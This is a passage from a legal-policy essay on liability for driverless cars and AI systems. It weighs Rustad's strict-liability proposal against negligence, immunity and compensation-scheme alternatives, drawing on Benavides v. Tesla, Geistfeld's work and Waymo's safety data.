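For software, Rustad relies on a 2017 article by Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University. Geistfeld considered a coding error that makes a car's operating system stop and the car crash. He argued that the claimant would not have to find the error, because the system had failed to drive the car, as its maker plainly intended it to do. Under the Third Restatement, the failure must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and must not be due solely to other causes.

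In the Tempe crash, the operating system kept running. Uber could have argued that the program worked as written, and Herzberg's family could have argued that it failed at its purpose of driving safely. Who is right depends on how a court describes the program's intended function.

Geistfeld, by then the reporter for an American Law Institute project on civil liability for AI, returned to that problem in July 2026. He contrasted AI with an airbag, for which engineers specify the physical conditions in which it should inflate. An airbag that meets the specification has not malfunctioned, even if a passenger is hurt. Developers typically write an AI safety measure as a goal, such as "do not crash" or "filter harmful content". Any harm the measure was supposed to prevent then departs from what the developer intended, so it counts as a malfunction and triggers strict liability, however good the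 system is. Geistfeld calls this a "perfection tax" on safety measures.

The tax exists, but how much it discourages safety depends on how likely a developer is to be held liable for leaving the measure out. Suppose a safeguard would reduce 100 equally serious injuries a year to five. With the safeguard, the developer pays for all five. Without it, the developer pays for the 100 only if a court finds that omitting the safeguard was a design defect. Ignoring the cost of the safeguard, omitting it is cheaper only if the chance of that finding is below 5%. Geistfeld's objection is therefore strongest for optional safeguards in products whose makers face little risk of a design claim, perhaps including some chatbots. It is weaker for driverless cars, because a carmaker can hardly design one without the goal of avoiding crashes.

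His solution returns to consumer expectations. A court would ask whether the system performed more dangerously than consumers expect after an adequate warning about its inherent dangers. That would revive the test that Rustad finds unsuitable and give warnings a purpose even where passengers cannot act on them. It fits poorly with a case like Herzberg's, in which a warning to the car's users would help decide the claim of a woman who never received it.

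Some accidents may have no discoverable cause. Vladeck (2014), in *Machines Without Principals*, sees no need for new rules as long as people can trace a machine's decisions to the design, programming and knowledge that humans put into it. He is less sure about fully autonomous machines, which will act on information they gather themselves in situations their makers did not anticipate. In a passage that Rustad quotes, Vladeck expects a few accidents that nobody can fairly attribute to a defect. He thinks the only feasible answer is to infer a defect from the accident, even when there is compelling evidence that there was none.

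The passage Rustad quotes goes well beyond the malfunction doctrine, which lets a manufacturer rebut the inference of a defect. It would make manufacturers liable for accidents whether or not the machine was defective, while still calling the basis for liability a "defect." Rustad does not say whether he accepts this. The Tempe crash gives no reason to think that accidents that can't be traced to human choices will be common, since investigators traced it to choices that people at Uber had made.

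### The cost of proof

Tracing a crash to those choices takes expertise. In Tempe, the Safety Board did that work at public expense, but a private claimant usually has to pay for an expert. The malfunction doctrine reduces this cost but doesn't eliminate it, because someone still has to rule out other causes, such as a worn brake or a careless repair.

Rustad points out that Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars claimants in federal court from using later repairs to prove a defect. If the maker changes the code after a crash and the problem disappears, the claimant cannot offer the new version as proof of a defect, even though it seems to be the reasonable alternative design. The claimant can use it for other purposes, such as showing that a fix was feasible if the maker denies it.

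Rustad suggests requiring driverless cars to carry event data recorders, as aircraft do. The American standard for recorders in ordinary cars dates from 2006 and does not cover the data that matter most in automated driving. Engineers he cites say that many collisions with pedestrians and cyclists do not trigger a recording.

### A jury's answer in *Benavides v. Tesla*

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami decided a case that resembled Williston in several ways. George McGee was driving a Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, on 25 April 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), it hit a parked SUV while Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside it. She died, and he was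 severely injured.

Judge Beth Bloom had let claims of defective design and failure to warn go to trial. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have kept drivers from using Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for. Tesla blamed McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's automatic speed control.

Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible for total losses of about $129 million. Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides' estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. Jurors added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing the total award against Tesla to about $243 million. It is not clear from the 33% share how much weight they gave to the design and how much to the warnings.

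The verdict supports Rustad's general view that juries can apply existing law to these machines. It also exposes a flaw in his list of what a claimant must prove. One item is that the occupant did not override a safety feature that would have prevented the accident. Taken literally, that requirement might have defeated the claims of two people who were standing by the road and had no control over McGee's driving. The jury instead divided the fault, which treats bystanders better.

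The case is weaker evidence for strict liability because more than four-fifths of the award is punitive damages, which depend on how badly the defendant behaved. Rustad found in a 1992 study that three-quarters of punitive awards in products cases between 1965 and 1990 involved failures to warn of known dangers or to fix them after sale. McGee was also supposed to be watching the road, so the jury did not have to decide what a manufacturer owes to people when nobody is driving its car.

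Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reported Tesla's first attempt to undo the result. Judge Bloom denied the request in February 2026, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla then appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida.

Several outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July 2026. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) describes the business lobby's brief as opposing a duty to adopt "non-standard automotive features". If the court agrees, it will be harder for claimants to propose an alternative design based on a safeguard that few carmakers have installed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court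 to reverse the judgment or at least limit punitive damages to three times the compensation. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would be about $128 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

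## The case for less liability, for negligence and for compensation schemes

Critics of broad liability fear that awards like the $243 million one against Tesla will delay driverless cars, which they expect to save lives. Rustad cites a federal estimate that 42,915 people died on American roads in 2021. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and caused half as many deaths per mile, about 2,100 fewer people would die each year. A legal rule that delayed those cars by five years would result in more than 10,000 additional deaths.

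Some critics would therefore limit liability. Others accept that someone should pay but prefer a negligence standard, different rules for different harms, or a compensation scheme that replaces lawsuits.

### Would liability keep safer machines off the road?

Overdeterrence occurs when liability discourages useful products along with dangerous ones. Rustad briefly raises the objection that strict liability may deter manufacturers from developing driverless cars and insurers from covering them, but does not answer it there. Carney (2026), in *Why are trial lawyers blocking robot cars?*, more bluntly calls the industry that profits from crash injuries the biggest obstacle to safer cars. But political opposition from injury lawyers differs from overdeterrence, and would not show that damages awards keep the cars off the road.

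Whether liability discourages a safer car depends partly on what human drivers would have paid. In a hypothetical city, human-driven taxis injure 100 people a year, at a cost of $500,000 each. Half the victims can prove that the driver was careless, so the taxi companies pay $25 million. Driverless taxis would injure only 20 people. Even if their maker had to compensate all 20, it would pay $10 million, less than the taxi companies pay now. If the maker had to pay for every injury, human-driven taxis would have lower legal costs only if the driverless ones injured more than 50 people. Strict products liability is narrower, because it covers only injuries that a defect caused.

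Larger awards can reverse the result. If juries awarded three times as much against a technology company as against a taxi firm, the technology company would owe $30 million for 20 injuries, and the taxi firm, with its human drivers, would owe less. Overdeterrence is therefore a better argument for limiting punitive damages than for rejecting strict liability.

Rustad's other arguments partly answer this. He thinks buyers should accept a higher price for each car in return for more safety. He also prefers preventing accidents to compensating for them, and compares the two to a fence at the top of a cliff and an ambulance in the valley. He and Koenig argued more generally in *In Defense of Tort Law* (2001) that tort lawsuits protect the public as well as compensate the victim. In his survey of American product cases from 1965 to 1990, he found only 355 punitive awards, about 14 a year. That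 is a good reply to the fear of frequent ruinous verdicts, but a count of verdicts leaves out products that companies never launched.

Hubbard (2014), in *Sophisticated Robots*, agrees with Rustad's main point that liability has not unduly hindered innovation in robotics. But he sees a drawback in current safety practice. Makers put dangerous robots behind barriers or program them to stop when a person comes near, which protects people but keeps them from working closely with the robots. Hubbard asks whether society gives up too many benefits for this level of protection.

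### Immunity and federal override

Rustad and Koenig opposed broad immunity for internet companies in 2005. In 2023 they proposed, in "The Case for a CDA Section 230 Notice-and-Takedown Duty", requiring providers to act once they had notice of unlawful material. Providers would keep some protection but lose it if they ignored a harm they knew about. Rustad also complains that the software industry has operated in a "liability-free zone" since it began. These positions suggest that he would oppose immunity for AI developers, at least for flaws they knew about and did not fix.

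Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a limited immunity in the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act. According to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, the bill would shield developers who meet certain conditions from civil liability for their systems' errors when licensed professionals use those systems in their work. In *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), the senator's office denies that this is blanket immunity and points to the disclosures developers would have to make. Doctors, lawyers and engineers would keep their duty to check the output.

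The bill would not protect the maker of a driverless taxi from claims by its passengers, but it could protect the maker of an AI system that a surgeon relies on. Rustad's least-cost argument would support the shield for errors the surgeon could easily catch, such as an implausible dose, but not for errors hidden in the code. The bill is unlikely to pass before the current Congress ends in January. The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker page, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, lists no co-sponsors and no action after the bill's introduction on 12 June 2025.

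Congress could also override state law, which is the source of most tort claims. Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* describes a June 2026 draft that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) identifies the draft's sponsors as Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Products liability law is not specific to AI, so the quoted wording would probably not affect ordinary injury claims.

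Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a Senate draft would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies. In October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. Neither proposal had become law by early December 2026.

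For cars, federal law can override a tort claim even if Congress passes no new statute. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the US Supreme Court barred a claim that a 1987 car should have had an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several restraint systems. If regulators gave manufacturers a similar choice in a standard for automated driving, *Geier* could block some of the design claims Rustad wants to encourage.

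### Negligence as the main rule

Henderson (2026), in *Rethinking Robot Liability*, opposes holding AI companies strictly liable for all the harm their systems cause, the way the law holds people who use dynamite. He argues that AI activities differ too much for such a rule, since an AI-enabled treadmill is far less dangerous than a demolition robot. He thinks negligence and products liability can handle most cases, as they have with earlier technologies. He would add specific statutes for potential catastrophes and leave most harms that involve no tort to insurance.

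Henderson also argues that no theory of tort law justifies one rule for AI and another for everyone else. Suppose a human taxi driver and a driverless taxi each brake half a second late at the same crossing, and each hits a pedestrian. Under strict liability for AI alone, only the pedestrian hit by the human driver would have to prove carelessness.

This criticism applies only partly to Rustad, whose claimants must prove a defect. He could also reply that the law already makes a similar distinction. A waitress cut by a defective bottle can recover from the bottler without proving carelessness, but a customer cut by a glass the waitress dropped must prove that she was careless.

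Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends negligence, with qualifications, for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots and AI agents. Products liability covers these models poorly because a developer may cause harm without selling anything, by giving a model away or using it only inside the company. Uber's test car raised the same problem. A negligence claim does not require a sale, and it lets a court take into account the benefits that a risky activity brings to outsiders, for which the developer earns nothing.

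Ramakrishnan would bring a malfunction doctrine into negligence law to help claimants with proof. If a model behaved much as a criminal would, or plainly violated legitimate expectations of safety, the case could go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. This would weaken one of Rustad's reasons for strict liability, the difficulty of proving carelessness. But the jury could still find that the developer had been careful, and the victim would then get nothing. Rustad would reject that result because he wants those who profit from a risk to pay for the injuries it causes.

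Ramakrishnan warns that tort liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He concludes that government bodies or neutral experts need the power to ensure that developers do both. Strict liability would ease the problem a little, since a company that did not look for a defect would still have to pay for the harm it caused. But the company would still have some reason not to test, because test records could help a claimant prove the defect, and evidence that the company knew of a danger could support punitive damages.

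### Different rules for different harms

Abraham and Sharkey, in *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), think that a single rule for all AI will usually be unworkable, whether it treats every system as a product or as a service, or gives all developers immunity. They would choose among negligence, products liability, strict liability and special statutes according to how the AI is used and the harm involved.

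They also think people exaggerate the "black box" problem, the difficulty of seeing how an AI system reached a decision. In a tort case, a court can decide whether a company acted reasonably or a design was defective without examining the system's reasoning, as it could have done in Herzberg's case.

Rustad's formal proposal is compatible with this approach because it covers only cars. His broader call to hold software makers accountable would need limits. *Tort Liability for Software Developers* suggests one by distinguishing built-in software from software that users maintain. Under that distinction, a passenger in a driverless taxi has a stronger case for strict liability than a company that installs an AI agent and ignores its security settings. Some machines would still be hard to classify. For example, a home robot that lifts an elderly man out of bed and also advises him on his medicines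 might fall under two rules.

### Paying victims without a lawsuit

*Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI* (Logue, 2026) proposes going further than Rustad for physical injuries. The companies that make and deploy AI systems would pay for every physical injury arising from the systems' use, regardless of fault. Logue models the scheme on workers' compensation. An agency would decide claims and pay benefits from a fixed schedule, and injured people would lose their state tort claims. Because the scheme covers deployers, it fills the gap Rustad left about fleet operators.

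Logue sets three conditions for such a scheme. The company must be able to prevent the harm more cheaply than anyone else, and it must respond to liability. Consumers must have little incentive to avoid the risk, partly because their health insurers do not charge them more for using dangerous AI products. The remaining injuries must be insurable, which means they should not all happen at once. Financial advice from AI fails the last condition because a market crash hurts many customers at the same time.

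Kenneth Abraham and Robert Rabin proposed a similar scheme for automated vehicles in 2019. Manufacturers would pay into a fund, and the scheme would begin once automated vehicles made up a quarter of all registered vehicles.

An invented example shows what victims would gain and lose under a compensation scheme. Driverless cars injure 100 people, of whom 40 can prove a defect and recover $500,000 each. The companies pay $20 million, and after lawyers take a third, each successful claimant keeps about $333,000. The other 60 receive nothing. Leaving aside administrative costs, a scheme with the same $20 million could pay all 100 people $200,000 each. The 60 would be better off, but the 40 who could prove a defect would each receive about $133,000 less.

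Rustad would probably object that fixed benefits do nothing to punish or expose a company that hid a danger. He describes tort lawsuits as private enforcement for a public purpose, and most of the award in *Benavides* was punitive. Logue's scheme could partly answer this objection by charging companies more when their products injure more people, as workers' compensation insurers commonly do with employers. But it would still treat a flaw that a company concealed the same as one it honestly missed.

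### Presumed negligence and safe harbours

Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), doubts that strict liability, negligence or compulsory insurance is adequate for AI robots. Unexpected behaviour is hard to call a defect when the makers want the robot to find its own solutions. It is also hard to take reasonable care against dangers nobody can foresee, and insurers would struggle to set premiums for them.

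He would therefore add specific duties to existing law. Companies would have to monitor their robots, build in emergency brakes and keep supporting and patching the software. A company that neglected these duties would be liable, while one that fulfilled them would be immune from products liability, and an injured person would have to prove negligence.

Rustad could accept Rachum-Twaig's duties but probably not the immunity. The Third Restatement, in a passage Rustad quotes, treats a product that violates a safety regulation as defective with respect to the risks the regulation addresses. Complying with the regulation counts in the manufacturer's favour but does not rule out a defect. Uber, which had disabled emergency braking, would probably have failed Rachum-Twaig's test. But a company could satisfy all three duties and still release software not designed for people crossing outside a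 crosswalk. Under Rachum-Twaig's rule, a victim's family would then have to prove negligence.

### Judging code and paying quickly

These writers disagree about how well courts can judge complex code. Rustad reports that lawyers say expert testimony on automotive code overwhelms many judges, who increasingly appoint technical advisers. Rachum-Twaig expects courts to struggle to set the right level of care, while Abraham and Sharkey are more confident. *Benavides* gives Abraham and Sharkey some support, though the jury did not have to resolve how Autopilot's code worked to find fault with where Tesla let drivers use it. Logue's scheme would avoid the need to judge code in most cases, but the agency would still have to decide whether the use of an AI system had caused the injury.

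Court cases can also take years. The verdict in *Benavides* came more than six years after the crash, and an appeal followed. Uber, by contrast, settled with Herzberg's family within weeks. When a company contests a claim, an agency paying fixed benefits would probably be faster than a court, but no such scheme exists yet for AI injuries.

### Evidence on safety and adoption

Research on older products is mixed on whether liability improves safety or slows innovation. John Graham's case studies of motor vehicle safety, published in 1991, found little evidence that carmakers needed the threat of expanded liability to make their safety improvements. This weakens Rustad's claim that lawsuits produced safer cars. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation* (1993), Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low to moderate liability costs increased manufacturers' product innovation,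 while very high costs reduced it.

Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2012) studied a 1994 law that ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft that were at least 18 years old. Accidents became less likely when the liability ended, apparently because owners and pilots took more care. That finding is hard to apply to driverless cars, whose passengers cannot drive more carefully.

A 2022 study by Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo is more relevant to Rustad's proposal because it concerns component suppliers. They found that innovation in medical implants fell sharply when the companies supplying polymers for them faced a surge in liability risk. A firm that sells image-recognition software to many industries might likewise stop selling to carmakers if one crash could cost it more than the contract was worth, though a specialist in driving software could not leave the market so easily.

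Driverless taxis now provide more direct evidence. Rustad expected full deployment to take decades, although he wrote that autonomous vehicles would often be seen on American highways by 2040. He cited a car insurance website's figures of 9.1 crashes per million miles for self-driving cars and 4.1 for human drivers, though injuries were less serious in the self-driving cars' crashes. In November 2026, Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers.

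Rustad's figures and Waymo's measure different things. California makes companies that test autonomous vehicles report any collision that damages property, so Rustad's higher rate may include many scrapes that human drivers would never report. Waymo's figures are more relevant to deaths and injuries, the main subject of his proposal.

Waymo expanded without any general immunity from injury claims, which is good evidence that ordinary tort law does not make driverless taxis impossible. They might still have arrived sooner under lighter liability. Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, can also absorb legal costs that might ruin a smaller competitor. The record does not show that fear of lawsuits made the cars safe, since Waymo also had to satisfy regulators and win over passengers. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several had entered a construction closure.

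General Motors' experience with Cruise also suggests that damages may not be the main threat to a robotaxi company. California suspended Cruise's permits in October 2023, weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise reportedly settled with the pedestrian for $8 million to $12 million, a small fraction of the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the business.

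Under Rustad's proposal, a good overall safety record would not defeat an individual claim. The risk-utility test compares a car with a safer version of the same car, so a car that crashes far less than human drivers can still have a defective design. Waymo also develops its own driving software, so its growth does not show how independent software suppliers would respond to the direct liability Rustad proposes.
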